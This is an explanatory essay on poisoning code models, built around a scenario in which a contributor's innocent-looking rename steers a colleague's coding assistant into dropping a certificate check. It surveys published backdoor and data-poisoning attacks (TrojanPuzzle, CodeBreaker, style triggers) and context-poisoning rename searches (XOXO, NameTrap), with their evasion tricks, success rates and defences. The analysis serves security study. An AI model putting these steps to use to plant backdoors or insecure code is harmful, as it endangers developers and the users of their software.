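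Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write in *Not In My Git Yard* that only "luck and manual review" stopped the known attempts to put backdoors into widely used projects. We know about these attempts because somebody noticed them, so we can't tell from them how many others succeeded.

### Why a rename gives a reviewer nothing to object to

A maintainer reviewing Ines's change from `SUPPLIER_URL` to `SUPPLIER_TEST_URL` would see passing tests, an unchanged address and an accurate description. A fussy reviewer might ask why the name needs the word "test". Ines could answer that she plans to add a separate setting for the live server, and few people would argue with a volunteer about that.

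The kernel patches contained a flaw that a reviewer could prove by following the object through the surrounding functions and seeing that the program could use its memory after releasing it. No analysis of Larder will find a flaw in the rename, because the danger lies in how a code model responds to the new name. To check this one-word change, the reviewer would need to know which assistant Tomas uses, guess what he will ask for next week, and run that request many times with each name.

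A configuration edit can look just as innocent. Someone might add an entry called `LEGACY_TLS_MODE` that no code reads yet. The name might still lead a model to write outdated, insecure connection code. If anyone asks, the contributor can say the entry is for the few restaurants that still have old tills.

Most odd names are harmless, so more suspicious reviewers would mainly reject honest contributions. Suppose a project receives 1,000 small renames and configuration edits a year, and one of them is a trigger. A reviewer suspicious enough to have a 50% chance of rejecting the trigger might also reject 5% of the honest edits, or about 50 a year. These numbers are invented, and 50% is a high estimate for a reviewer acting only on a feeling about a name.

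### The developer as the last human check

Tomas is in a better position than the colleague who merged the rename, because the payload, a missing certificate check, is visible in the function on his screen. The experiment by Oh and colleagues suggests that he may well accept the code anyway.

Ten of the developers had a poisoned tool that wrote code from a description, ten had a poisoned tool that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. Everyone had to encrypt some data, query a database and look up an internet address with a system command. The researchers didn't tell them that the tools were poisoned or that the study was about security. The table shows how many developers in each group produced insecure code and, in brackets, the share who did so by accepting the poisoned suggestion.

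| Insecure result | Poisoned generation tool | Poisoned completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database query open to SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| System command open to injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

In the database row, nine of the ten developers without an AI tool also wrote a vulnerable query, so a high acceptance rate, there or in the other rows, doesn't by itself mean that the poisoning made the code less secure. The weak encryption mode is better evidence of harm, because eight of the ten developers who used the generation tool chose it, compared with only one of the nine who finished that task without a tool. The groups are small, though, so one person can change a figure by ten percentage points or more.

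The developers with the completion tool did better partly by accident. Most of them looked for examples on the web first, and when they pasted in a complete piece of code, the tool had nothing left to suggest. One developer chose a secure encryption mode but then, while fixing an unrelated error, accepted the tool's suggestion of the weak mode. In interviews, participants said they had mainly checked whether the code worked, a check that Tomas's function would pass.

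Twelve of the 30 participants worked in cybersecurity, and they weren't clearly better than the others at resisting the poisoned suggestions. One of them prevented both kinds of injection with the generation tool after repeatedly asking it for more secure code, but still accepted the fixed key and the weak mode. Several participants blamed the time limit. The tasks were also unrelated to the participants' jobs, and the model was small by today's standards, so the exact rates may not apply to a maintainer like Tomas working on his own project with a current assistant.

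Somebody else could still catch the flaw after Tomas accepts the function. Skipping a certificate check is a well-known mistake, and a colleague asked to look for security problems would have a reasonable chance of spotting it. But the function arrives as a maintainer's own change, and small teams often merge those without review. Unless Larder requires a second approval for everyone, its maintainers may review only the rename, which contains no flaw.

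## How does poisoned code in repositories change a model trained on it?

In the Larder example, Tomas's assistant left out the certificate check because of a name it had just read in the project. A model could also leave out the check because of something it learned in training. Someone who searched every commit in Larder's history might then find no cause for the flaw, because the planted material would be in other people's projects, which somebody had copied into a training set, perhaps a year before Tomas asked for his function.

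### How a model learns the link

A code model learns by predicting existing code one token at a time, where a token is a word, a symbol or a piece of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more likely. Training does not check whether the code is secure, or even whether it runs.

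An attacker can use this to plant a habit:

1. The attacker chooses a context in which developers make a security decision, such as a call to an encryption library, and a payload to follow it.
2. The attacker collects ordinary files that contain this context and replaces the safe continuation with the payload.
3. The altered files get into a training set.
4. During training, the model adjusts to each altered file. The files have little in common except the context and the payload, so the adjustments that add up are the ones that link the two.
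5. A developer writes the same context in an unrelated project, and the model suggests the payload.

A few poisoned files can be enough to change a model because training changes it most where its prediction was most wrong. Schuster and colleagues looked at a point in a program where the author had to choose an encryption mode. Before poisoning, their model gave the safer CBC mode a probability of 91.7% and the insecure ECB mode 3.8%. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for how strongly a training file pushes the model towards the answer it contains, which is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model had given that answer. A poison file with ECB in that position pushes with a strength of 0.96, about twelve times the 0.08 of a clean file with CBC. As the model's probability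 for ECB rises, each further poison file has less effect.

Poison files compete mainly with the clean files that contain the same context, so they don't have to outweigh the whole training set. Those clean files can be rare. Only 2% of the repositories in Schuster's training data contained code that selects a mode for AES, a common encryption method. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, searched about 40% of a collection of 614,901 Python files for a certain safe way to send a file to a web browser, and found it in 88 of the files searched. At that rate, 80,000 random files would include about 30 such examples, while the attack added 160 poisoned ones.

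### Counting the poison and measuring success

The poisoning rate is the share of training files that are poisoned. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) added 20 poison files to 80,000 clean ones, a rate of about 0.025%. Training updates the model after each batch of files. With batches of 96 files, the size that Aghakhani and colleagues used, one pass through such a set would take 834 updates, and at most 20 of them would involve a poison file.

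The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model produces the payload. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, define it in a way that amounts to

ASR = (1 / |T|) × Σ 1[M(x) = τ], summed over every x in T

where T is a set of inputs that contain the trigger, M is the poisoned model and τ is the output the attacker wants. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the model produces that output and 0 otherwise. The same formula applied to inputs without the trigger gives the false trigger rate. An attacker wants this close to zero, since a payload that turns up at random is more likely to attract attention.

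Researchers differ over what counts as a success. Schuster and colleagues report how often the payload is the model's top suggestion. Aghakhani and colleagues use attack@k, which counts a prompt as a success if any of the first k suggestions contains the payload. Attack@k can make an attack look much stronger. A model with an independent 5% chance of writing the payload in each suggestion would score about 40% on attack@10.

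### The early attacks on code completion

The attacks that researchers published between 2020 and 2024 targeted models that are tiny and outdated by today's standards. But most later work reuses their methods, and these attacks are still the clearest demonstrations that planted files can make a model write vulnerable code.

Schuster and colleagues attacked Pythia, which suggested only attributes, such as the name of a function in a library, and a model based on GPT-2 with a little over 100 million parameters. They trained both on 2,800 popular Python repositories plus poison files, which numbered 800 to 2,400 in most attacks. In the GPT-2 model, ECB was never the top suggestion in the test files before poisoning and was the top suggestion in all of them afterwards. An outdated version of the protocol that secures web connections rose from 2.2% to 90.5%, and a dangerously weak setting for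 password-based encryption rose from 0.6% to 77.4%. Pythia was harder to poison, with the outdated protocol reaching 39.5% and ECB never becoming the top suggestion. Neither model got worse at completing other code.

An attacker can also try to target one repository or developer. Files from the same source often share a line near the top, such as a copyright notice, an author's email address or the import of an internal module. The attacker copies that line into the files with the payload, then adds similar files that leave out the line and have safe code in place of the payload. If this works, the model learns to suggest the payload only when the line is present.

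In practice the targeting was imprecise. With 3,000 files of each kind, the GPT-2 model made ECB its top suggestion in 49.5% of the target's files, but also in 22.0% of other people's. When the attacker could tamper with the model directly, the figures were 73.6% and 0.3%. One attack on Pythia reached 96.7% for the target and 11.7% for everyone else. Suggesting ECB in other people's files is a problem for an attacker who wants to reach only Larder, because each suggestion gives someone else a chance to notice that something is wrong.

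Scanners can easily find a file full of insecure code. When Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the basic attack, which they call Simple, one rule in the scanner Semgrep caught every poison file for one of their payloads. They designed two other attacks to evade scanners. Covert puts the whole poisoned file inside a docstring, a block of text that documents Python code and never runs, because scanners usually skip such text. TrojanPuzzle also leaves out part of the payload.

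One payload in TrojanPuzzle is `jinja2.Template().render()`, which builds a web page without neutralising malicious user input. In each copy of a poisoned file, a random word replaces `render` in the payload, and the same word appears in an import line further up. One copy might have "Home" in both places and another "family". From enough copies, the model learns to copy the word from the import line into the payload. Over 98% of the real files of this kind that TrojanPuzzle collected have `render` in an import line, because they import the safe function `render_template`. In a real project, the model therefore fills the gap with `render` and completes a payload that never appeared whole in the poisoned files.

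The tests used a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, an open model family. The training set for this stage had 80,000 files, of which 160 were poison (16 copies of each of ten files). Averaged over four kinds of vulnerability, attack@10 was 41.9% for Simple, 41.3% for Covert and 20.4% for TrojanPuzzle. Hiding the code in a docstring therefore barely lowered the success rate, while hiding part of the payload roughly halved it. Results were slightly lower for a version with 2.7 billion parameters. Some of the success wasn't due to the poison, because for one of the four vulnerabilities the original model already produced the payload for 12.5% of prompts.

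CodeBreaker, the attack in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), uses GPT-4 to rewrite the payload so that it is still vulnerable but scanners, including language models, no longer detect it. Gao and colleagues describe three versions. One loads the dangerous library under an innocent name, another stores the library's name in encoded form and decodes it when the program runs, and the third builds the name from character codes.

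The model learns to write the disguised code, so the disguise may evade scans of both the training set and the developer's project. It might work less well on a developer who reads the suggestion, who may wonder why the code spells out "jinja2" one character at a time.

### What 20 files did

Gao and colleagues poisoned some models to test a tool they had built for tracing poison to its source. Their tests give a more recent comparison of the early attacks under equal conditions, although the models are again from the CodeGen family. Each attack used 20 poison files among 80,000 clean ones, except TrojanPuzzle, which needs seven variants of each file. The percentages are attack success rates for three payloads.

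| Attack | Poison files | Web page built without escaping | Certificate check turned off | Server open to every network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20 | 52% | 89% | 85% |
| Covert | 20 | 35% | 76% | 61% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 140 | 17% | 23% | 23% |
| CodeBreaker, renamed library | 20 | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| CodeBreaker, encoded name | 20 | 65% | 64% | 62% |
| CodeBreaker, character codes | 20 | 57% | 41% | 59% |

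Tomas's function lacks a certificate check, and 20 files were enough to make the model produce that flaw in 89% of the prompts. But those prompts contained the attacker's trigger, which in these tests was a comment with particular wording. Tomas is unlikely to write that comment by chance, so somebody would have to add it to Larder. Ines could do so if the assistant reads a file she is allowed to edit, and a comment is even easier to get past a reviewer than a renamed setting. This kind of attack would need both a poisoned model and a planted comment in the project. The attacks by Schuster and colleagues need only the poisoned model, because their triggers are lines that developers write anyway.

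### Summaries, coding styles and better-chosen samples

Poison can also affect models that help people review code, such as code summarizers, which describe in plain language what a function or pull request does. Wang and colleagues poisoned three of them: CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker adds a line that never runs to a function, such as an error message that appears only if 1 is less than 0, and replaces the function's description with a reassuring sentence. The poisoned model then gives that description to any function that contains the line, whatever the function does.

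In most of Wang and colleagues' experiments with 10,000 training samples, the attack's success rate rose from zero to over 80% as the number of poisoned samples increased from three to nine. They then kept the number of poisoned samples at 20 and made the training set larger. They chose 20 because half the repositories in CodeSearchNet, a widely used dataset, supply at least 20 Java functions, so a single repository could provide all the poisoned samples.

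In sets of 100,000 to 300,000 samples, the fixed line worked more than 70% of the time on CodeT5 and more than 60% on CodeT5+, but never on PLBART. With the full 454,451 samples, its success rate fell below 3%. The best result for any type of trigger was 14.1%, and some triggers didn't work at all. Wang and colleagues present this as a successful attack on the full dataset, which is technically right but makes the attack sound more reliable than it was.

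Most of their experiments also updated the model after every single sample, which favours the attacker because no clean samples dilute the effect of a poisoned one. When they raised the batch size from 1 to 32 at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, average success fell from over 80% to under 5%. The small-batch results may therefore apply more to someone adapting a small model on one machine than to companies with a lot of hardware, which can train in much larger batches.

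A line that never runs looks odd to a reviewer, so Ye and colleagues use a coding style as the trigger instead. For example, the attacker writes `i = i + 1` instead of `i++`, names the loop variables `o` and `p`, or moves a loop's condition into its body. The program behaves the same, and automatic formatters don't change these styles. They pick styles that appear in less than 10% of public code, because a model would otherwise see the trigger too often in harmless files. They also prefer styles that a model learns quickly, which they measure by how far its error on triggered examples falls over the first few passes through the data.

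The attack's success rate was often above 93% in models of up to 3 billion parameters when 5% of the training data was poisoned, which is almost 1,100 examples in one of the datasets. A pull request with unusual loops has a decent chance of being accepted, but an attacker would need a great many of them. *Poison with Style* also uses coding style as a trigger and reports vulnerable code in 95% of cases for one type of flaw. But its attacker trains the model directly, so the result doesn't show what planted files could do.

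Lee and colleagues study which samples to poison when an attacker can afford only a few. The attacker trains a model of their own and gives each candidate x a score:

score(x) = |log p(y* | x with the trigger) − log p(y* | x with the trigger neutralised)|

Here y* is the output the attacker wants. A high score means the trigger, rather than something else in the sample, is moving the model towards that output. The attacker keeps the high-scoring samples, replaces the rest with new candidates and repeats.

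The attack was tested on CodeBERT, a small model, trained here to tell vulnerable code from safe code. With 21 of the 21,854 training samples poisoned (0.1%), the model classified 61 to 93% of vulnerable examples containing the trigger as safe, depending on the trigger. A model trained without poisoned data made the same mistake on 51 to 63% of them. Poisoning therefore raised the error rate by 3 to 29 percentage points, depending on the trigger. The increase was largest for renaming a function, the trigger most like Ines's change.

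The results for code repair are easier to interpret because a clean model would almost never produce the attacker's "repair", which contains an infinite loop. With 93 of the 46,680 samples (0.2%) poisoned, the attack's success rate was 61 to 88%, compared with 48 to 73% when the samples to poison were chosen at random.

Ines would struggle to copy this method. The attacker in these experiments chooses from the entire training set, while Ines can edit one file in one project. The attacker also sets the answer treated as correct for each poisoned sample. That's realistic for code completion, where the answer is the next line of code, and for summaries, where a contributor can write the function's description. But whoever compiles a dataset of vulnerable code usually decides which examples count as vulnerable, so Ines couldn't get her flawed code labelled safe just by committing it.

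### Does a bigger training set help?

The largest study of how many poison files an attack needs suggests that attackers need far fewer in a large training set than a fixed percentage would require. At Gao's rate of 0.025%, they would need 250,000 poison files in a set of a billion, so size would offer good protection if that rate held.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with more data for the larger models. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise the model at every size. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training that adapts an already trained model.

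In the 250-document result, the model learned to produce meaningless text after a trigger phrase, not vulnerable code. This is probably easier to teach, since the same nonsense works in any context, whereas a useful security flaw has to fit the developer's own variables and look like a sensible answer to the request. We can't conclude that 250 files would make a commercial code model skip certificate checks. It could take more, or fewer if the context is rare enough.

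The finding that the number of poisoned samples needed barely grows with the training set is more likely to carry over to code, and some code experiments agree with it. When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled their training set to 160,000 files without adding poison, attack@10 fell only from 41.9% to 36.3% for Simple and from 20.4% to 20.0% for TrojanPuzzle. Wang and colleagues found that a poisoning rate of 0.01% failed in a set of 10,000, where it amounts to one sample, but worked on two of their models in a set of 200,000, where it amounts to 20.

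In their tests on the full dataset of 454,451 samples, though, the same 20 poisoned samples that usually worked among 300,000 had little effect. The number of poisoned samples seems to predict an attack's success better than the percentage does, but extra clean data can still weaken an attack, at least in small models with little poison. An attacker would therefore have trouble knowing in advance how many files they need.

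### How code gets into a training set

Nobody can read every file in a large training set, so the people who compile one rely on simple rules, and a common rule is to choose popular repositories. Schuster and colleagues took the 3,400 Python repositories with the most stars, after dropping very short or very long files. Gao and colleagues took Python repositories created between 2017 and 2022 with at least 100 stars, which gave them over a million files.

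Some datasets also select code by licence. The Stack, a public dataset that Ye and colleagues used to measure how common each coding style is, collects code from 30 million GitHub repositories whose licences let others reuse it freely. A licence only determines whether a company may use the code, so an attacker can get past this filter by attaching a suitable licence to poisoned code.

People who build training datasets also remove duplicates. This could make TrojanPuzzle less effective, because it depends on many near-identical copies of a few files. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add random comments to make the copies less similar, but they didn't test this. They removed duplicates from their own dataset before making the copies and adding them.

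Stars are the closest thing to a quality check among these rules, but people star whole projects, not individual commits. If Larder is popular enough, a dataset compiler copies the whole repository, including `settings.py` as Ines left it. The maintainer who spent a minute on her pull request may have been the only person to review her change before it entered a training set, and probably wasn't thinking about training sets.

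Removing poisoned code from a repository may not help if developers have already collected it for training. One version of CodeGen was trained on Python code that its developers collected from GitHub in October 2021. If a maintainer had removed a bad line that November, it would still have been in the training data.

An attacker can avoid reviewers by publishing a repository instead, but then has to make it look popular. Schuster and colleagues found several online services that claimed to sell stars, forks, watchers and followers. Wang and colleagues describe the same trade, in which sellers create many accounts to promote a repository. An attacker may need few stars, since Gao's threshold was only 100.

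This is good evidence that stars are easy to fake, but much weaker evidence that fake stars have got poisoned code into a real model, because none of these researchers bought stars for a repository and then checked whether a dataset included it. Wang and colleagues say that such methods take a lot of resources and don't guarantee that the code will be included.

### The steps that the experiments skip

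In all the data-poisoning experiments above, the researchers put the poison directly into a training set. None of them got poisoned code merged into someone else's project, waited for a dataset to pick it up and then tested the resulting model. Their success rates therefore apply only to poison that has already survived review, collection and filtering.

Some of them did test individual obstacles. Aghakhani and colleagues ran a scanner on their Simple files, and CodeBreaker tested its disguises against several kinds of scanner. Ye and colleagues asked people to look for triggers and found that unusual styles were harder to spot than inserted code. Lee and colleagues list what a poisoned file needs to survive data filtering, such as code that compiles and behaves as before, but they use these requirements to choose triggers and don't test whether real filters let the files through. A later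 section covers the problems with detection methods.

Maintainers would probably reject many of these poison files if a stranger submitted them, though an attacker could put them in their own repository. Schuster and colleagues required only that theirs be valid Python, not that they work, so they might well fail a project's tests. A Covert file is an entire program inside a docstring. A TrojanPuzzle attack needs many copies of a file in which random words have replaced part of the code. The style triggers are much better suited to pull requests, but their best results required poisoning 5% of the data.

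Another problem for someone like Ines is that she can change only one file, while even the smallest attack in Gao's comparison used 20. She could try many projects instead. One account, belonging to the AI agent Kai Gritun, got commits into 22 projects within days, though nothing suggests that those commits contained poison.

The number of changes an attacker has to send depends on how many get lost along the way. If an attacker proposes m poisoned files, the expected number that reach the model is

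m × P(merged) × P(collected | merged) × P(kept | collected)

If a quarter of the proposed files are merged, half of those are in projects that the dataset includes, and filtering removes half of what remains, an attacker would have to propose 320 files to get 20 into the training set. These rates are invented, and a real attacker would also have to avoid attracting attention after the first few rejections. An attacker who owns a repository doesn't need anyone else to merge the files, but the chance that the dataset includes the repository then depends on how well the fake stars work.

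## How can a harmless-looking commit change what a coding assistant writes?

Poisoning a training set takes many files and a long wait, and the poisoned model may never reach Tomas. Ines can avoid these problems if his assistant reads her file while he works. Štorek and colleagues call this cross-origin context poisoning, or XOXO. "Cross-origin" means that the text the model receives comes from more than one author. Their attacker is a contributor with commit rights who edits shared code without changing what the program does, for example by renaming a variable. The edit contains no malicious code and no instructions to the model, unlike attacks that hide commands for a coding agent in a README.

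### How an assistant builds its prompt

A coding assistant offers a fixed set of actions, such as completing or explaining code, and has a template for each. When a developer asks for a function, the assistant fills in the template with the developer's unfinished code, their description of the function and snippets from elsewhere in the project, without marking who wrote each part.

The seven assistants that Štorek and colleagues examined differed in how widely they searched for snippets. Continue used only the file that the developer was editing. Codeium, Cursor, Replit and Tabnine also used other files in the project, and GitHub Copilot and Cody used other projects as well. Developers could add material by attaching a file or naming a folder, but they couldn't exclude, view or log what the assistant had chosen. Tomas would therefore have had no easy way to find out that the model had received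 `settings.py`.

### One renamed variable in Copilot

The researchers demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot, using a website built with Django, a Python framework. In their scenario, a developer is about to add a feature for searching a list of questions. The attacker expects the new code to go in `views.py`, where Django projects usually keep such code, and knows that Copilot includes the whole file in its prompt. The attacker renames a variable in that file from `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES`, which doesn't change how the website works.

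A raw query is a database command that the programmer writes as text instead of letting Django build it. With the old name in the file, Copilot wrote a search function that relied on Django to make the user's input safe. With the new name, Copilot put the user's text into a database command unchecked, which left the site open to SQL injection. Copilot's filter for vulnerable suggestions didn't block this one.

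Copilot gave the vulnerable answer consistently over several sessions, and only when the attacker had renamed the variable. Its temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, was only 0.1. The attack also worked when the variable was in another file, `models.py`, and `views.py` imported it.

The rename may have worked because the old name sounds like an option that someone could turn off, while the new one sounds more like a description of how the project handles its queries, but this is only a guess. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) suggests a more general but unproven explanation, that models may rely heavily on meaningful names. This usually helps, because most names describe the code accurately, but a misleading name can change a model's answer even when the code's behaviour stays the same.

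Štorek and colleagues reported the problem to GitHub, which they say has since addressed it. They base this on later tests, in which the specific attack appeared to be fixed. Other renames may still be harmful.

### Searching for a rename that works

An attacker could look for such names by hand, but Štorek and colleagues automated the search. Their program, Greedy Cayley Graph Search, replaces a name everywhere it appears with another name taken from public Python code, and it can combine several replacements. A Cayley graph is a mathematical map of everything that such combinations can produce. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the program needs a sign that it's getting closer to a faulty answer.

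It uses the model's confidence as that sign, because earlier research had found that models tend to be more confident when they are right. For a piece of code c and the model's answer y, the confidence score is

α(c) = (1 / |y|) × Σ log p(y_t | c, y_<t), summed over every token in y

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability the model gave to each token after processing the code and the tokens before it. The score is the average log-probability per token. It would be about −0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and about −0.51 if every token had a probability of 0.6.

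The search relies on a pattern that the researchers call monotonicity. If renames g₁ and g₂ each lower the model's confidence, making both tends to lower it further:

α(g₁ · g₂(c)) ≤ min(α(g₁(c)), α(g₂(c)))

Two renames that each lower a model's confidence tend to lower it further when combined, though not always. In tests on pairs of these renames, the score after both tended to be below the lower of the two separate scores, with p-values below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so chance is a very poor explanation. The p-values don't show how large the extra drop was.

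The search has three steps:

1. Try a batch of single renames and record the model's confidence after each. Stop if one of them produces a faulty answer.
2. Otherwise, go back to the original code and add the renames one at a time, starting with the one that gave the lowest confidence. Check the model's answer after each addition.
3. If that fails too, start again with a new batch, until the limit on queries runs out.

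Step 2 needs token probabilities to rank the renames, and some companies don't provide them. Anthropic didn't provide them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the researchers skipped that step and kept trying new batches of single renames. This still worked very well. On the open models, the guided search raised the success rate for ordinary bugs by at most 8.79 percentage points, so most of the attack's success seems to come from trying many names.

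### Results on eight models

The researchers tested the attack on short Python problems, not on real projects. Each prompt also included three solved problems, picked at random from the same set, to stand in for the code an assistant would gather. The attacker could rename things in those three solutions. Two of the problem sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, test ordinary programming. The third, CWEval, tests whether code both works and is secure.

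The attack success rate here is the share of the model's originally correct answers that the attack made faulty. A new answer counted as buggy if it failed at least one test, and as vulnerable if it passed every functional test but failed at least one security test. The table shows results for four of the eight models.

| Model | Bugs, HumanEval+ | Bugs, MBPP+ | Vulnerabilities, CWEval | Average queries per CWEval attack |
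|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% | 4,690 |
| GPT 4.1 | 81.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 4,144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 99.9% | 54.0% | 3,719 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 90.7% | 99.9% | 66.7% | 2,984 |

Across the eight models, the average was 83.67% for bugs and 52.26% for vulnerabilities, and the highest vulnerability rate was 66.67%. The 73.20% in the paper's abstract combines both kinds of test. There were 17 types of vulnerability.

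In the examples the researchers examined closely, the rename caused the model to leave out or weaken a safety check. One task was to write a function that follows a link only if it leads to a given website. The attack renamed a variable from `results` to `adapter_mode` in an unrelated function that saves text to a file. GPT 4.1 then wrote a check that tested only the end of the address, so a function restricted to example.com would also have accepted attackerswebsiteexample.com. The function worked on ordinary links, and to catch the flaw a reviewer would have had to notice that the check didn't require a full stop before the domain name.

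Some of the ordinary bugs would also be hard to find. For 48.72% of the HumanEval+ problems, at least one model wrote faulty code that still passed more than 90% of the tests.

### What the success rates measure

These rates measure how often a search found at least one rename that worked, not the chance that any one rename works. If each rename had an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of working, an attacker who tried 5,000 would find at least one that worked about 63% of the time. This is still bad for the defender, because the attacker can run the whole search in private and commit only a rename that worked.

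The vulnerability figures also come from few problems. Without an attack, the models solved between 36% and 52% of CWEval, and every score was a multiple of 4%, which is consistent with a set of 25 problems. If the set has 25 problems, Claude's 40% means the attack succeeded on four of ten problems, and GPT 4.1's 50% means six of twelve.

A bigger problem for someone like Ines is that the search picks odd names. A reviewer may well ask why `results` has become `adapter_mode`. Another successful attack changed `get_welcome_message` to `configuredtargets`, which is even harder to explain. Štorek and colleagues checked how natural the changes were with CodeBLEU, which measures how similar two pieces of code are, but didn't ask any reviewers. The scores in the vulnerability tests were above 98 out of 100, but replacing one sensible name with a silly one barely affects such a score. The Copilot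 rename would probably pass review, but it's a single example, and the success rates don't show how many of the automatically found renames would pass.

Choosing the context at random could have made the attack either harder or easier than it would be in practice. The researchers argue that it made their test a hard one for the attacker, since a real assistant would gather code more relevant to the task. That's plausible, and the renamed variable in the Copilot attack was about database queries. But each name stands out more in a prompt with three short functions than in one with thousands of lines from a real project. The prompt also told the model to follow the naming conventions and style of those functions, and to reuse them if possible, which may have made the attack easier than it would be without such instructions.

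### Whether the model sees the edit

The rename has no effect unless the assistant includes the renamed code in the prompt. In the benchmark tests, the researchers put the edited code in the prompt themselves. In the Copilot attack, they knew the assistant would send the whole file.

An attacker is often less certain that the planted material will reach the model. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) describes a related attack that plants a vulnerable code sample in systems that look up examples before writing code. The system's owner must first add the attacker's source to the collection, and a search must then find the planted sample. Some systems also have a second ranking step that may drop it. Ines's rename doesn't need the first step, because `settings.py` is already part of Larder. But if Tomas's assistant selects only `network.py` as context for his download function, her attack fails even though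 nobody blocked it.

The search in the XOXO attack also assumes that the attacker can reproduce the victim's context, but Tomas may have written 50 new lines that morning that Ines has never seen. Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that a rename found in one context may not work in another. Moving the variable to a different file didn't stop the Copilot attack, but nobody has measured how often a trigger survives a week of other people's commits.

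### Newer models

The two commercial models in the XOXO tests date from October 2024 and April 2025, and both are now well behind the best. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the attack on newer models. Its tests ran XOXO on Python files with missing sections, and the attack succeeded only 2.1% of the time. But they allowed it 200 queries, while the original vulnerability tests used thousands per problem on average, so the result is weak evidence on whether newer models resist the full search.

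Their own attack uses names chosen for their meaning. A coding agent changes names in the file to suggest that the insecure choice is normal there, for example that a command comes from a trusted source or that the program needs an outdated method for compatibility. After each round, a fresh agent session fills in the missing code and two scanners check the result. The attacker runs up to ten rounds and keeps the first version that leads to the desired flaw. These names are much closer to Ines's `SUPPLIER_TEST_URL` and are easier to defend in a pull request than `adapter_mode`.

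Chang and colleagues tested six coding agents running the same mid-sized open model, Qwen 3.5 27B. On average, the flaw appeared in 31.1% of completions with the attacker's chosen names, compared with 11.8% with random names and 6.6% with neutral ones. The researchers had kept only files that produced no flaw in ten attempts before any renaming. Some of those files probably passed by chance, so the reported 0% for clean code is too low a baseline, which is why the comparison with neutral names matters. The 31.1% also covers only files for which the attacker had already found names that worked in a test, and some searches found none.

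The attack's success rate varied a lot between models. With three of the agents, it was 5 to 12% for GPT-5.4-mini and 9 to 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and one pairing of an agent with an open model reached 75%. The attacker didn't need to know which model the victim used. For one type of flaw, names found with one model worked at least once on another in 171 of 261 combinations. The ten models tested didn't include the most capable ones from OpenAI or Anthropic.

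Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested leading models in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, though not with renames. They took 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects and made two versions of each project. The task was the same in both versions, but code similar to the missing section had a safety check in only one.

All five models, including the newest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The drop averaged 35.4 percentage points and ranged from 25 to 49. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. Telling the agents to follow the project's style made the drop larger for every model, which supports the concern about the instructions in the XOXO prompt.

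The study didn't cover deliberate attacks, and a missing safety check is a real flaw that a reviewer could find, so the study doesn't show that a harmless rename would work on these models. In a second experiment, the agents wrote web applications that didn't depend on the surrounding code. Insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of correct and secure programs by only 3.4 points on average, and code with types of flaw that didn't apply to the task had little consistent effect. An attacker targeting current agents would probably do better with an edit closely related to the expected task than with a random name in an unrelated function.

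Another study suggests that most harmless edits have little effect. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made random behaviour-preserving edits to projects and asked agents to fix known bugs in them. They ran each of 54 tasks 20 times without edits and 20 times with different sets of edits, to separate the edits' effect from normal variation between runs. The share of bugs fixed fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 configurations. In one run, the agent found the strange changes in the commit history and reverted them.

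The study measured bug fixing, not security, and its edits were random, so an attacker who chose them carefully could do more damage. Still, judging by these results, most renames are probably harmless to current agents, and an attacker using XOXO has to find one that isn't. None of these studies ran the full XOXO search on a leading 2026 model, so we don't know how hard it would be to find one.

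### Defences

Štorek and colleagues trained three models on examples of the attack, but the search still succeeded against over 87% of the examples. The training helped only CodeT5+, where the success rate fell from 97.8% to 87.4% and the attack needed about two and a half times as many queries. All three were small models that judge whether code contains a defect and don't write code, so the result is weak evidence of what similar training would do for a large code model.

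The researchers discuss several other defences without testing them. An assistant could replace every descriptive name with a meaningless one before sending code to the model. That would remove the attacker's trigger, but also information that the model needs to write good code. The assistant could also log what it sent, which would help someone trace a bad suggestion back to Ines's commit after the damage was done. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), a study of assistants that predict a developer's next edit, recommends that companies document which context their assistants gather and give users control over it. Assistants could also label each snippet by author, but this helps only if something then treats the less trusted snippets differently.

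Asking for secure code is easier, but unreliable. Chang and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent to avoid known types of vulnerability. Across 30 combinations of agent and model, the attack's average success rate fell only from 22.3% to 19.2%, and it rose in 15 of them. The leading models responded better in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, where a general security reminder reduced the effect of insecure similar code on all five. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time when the similar code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it wasn't.

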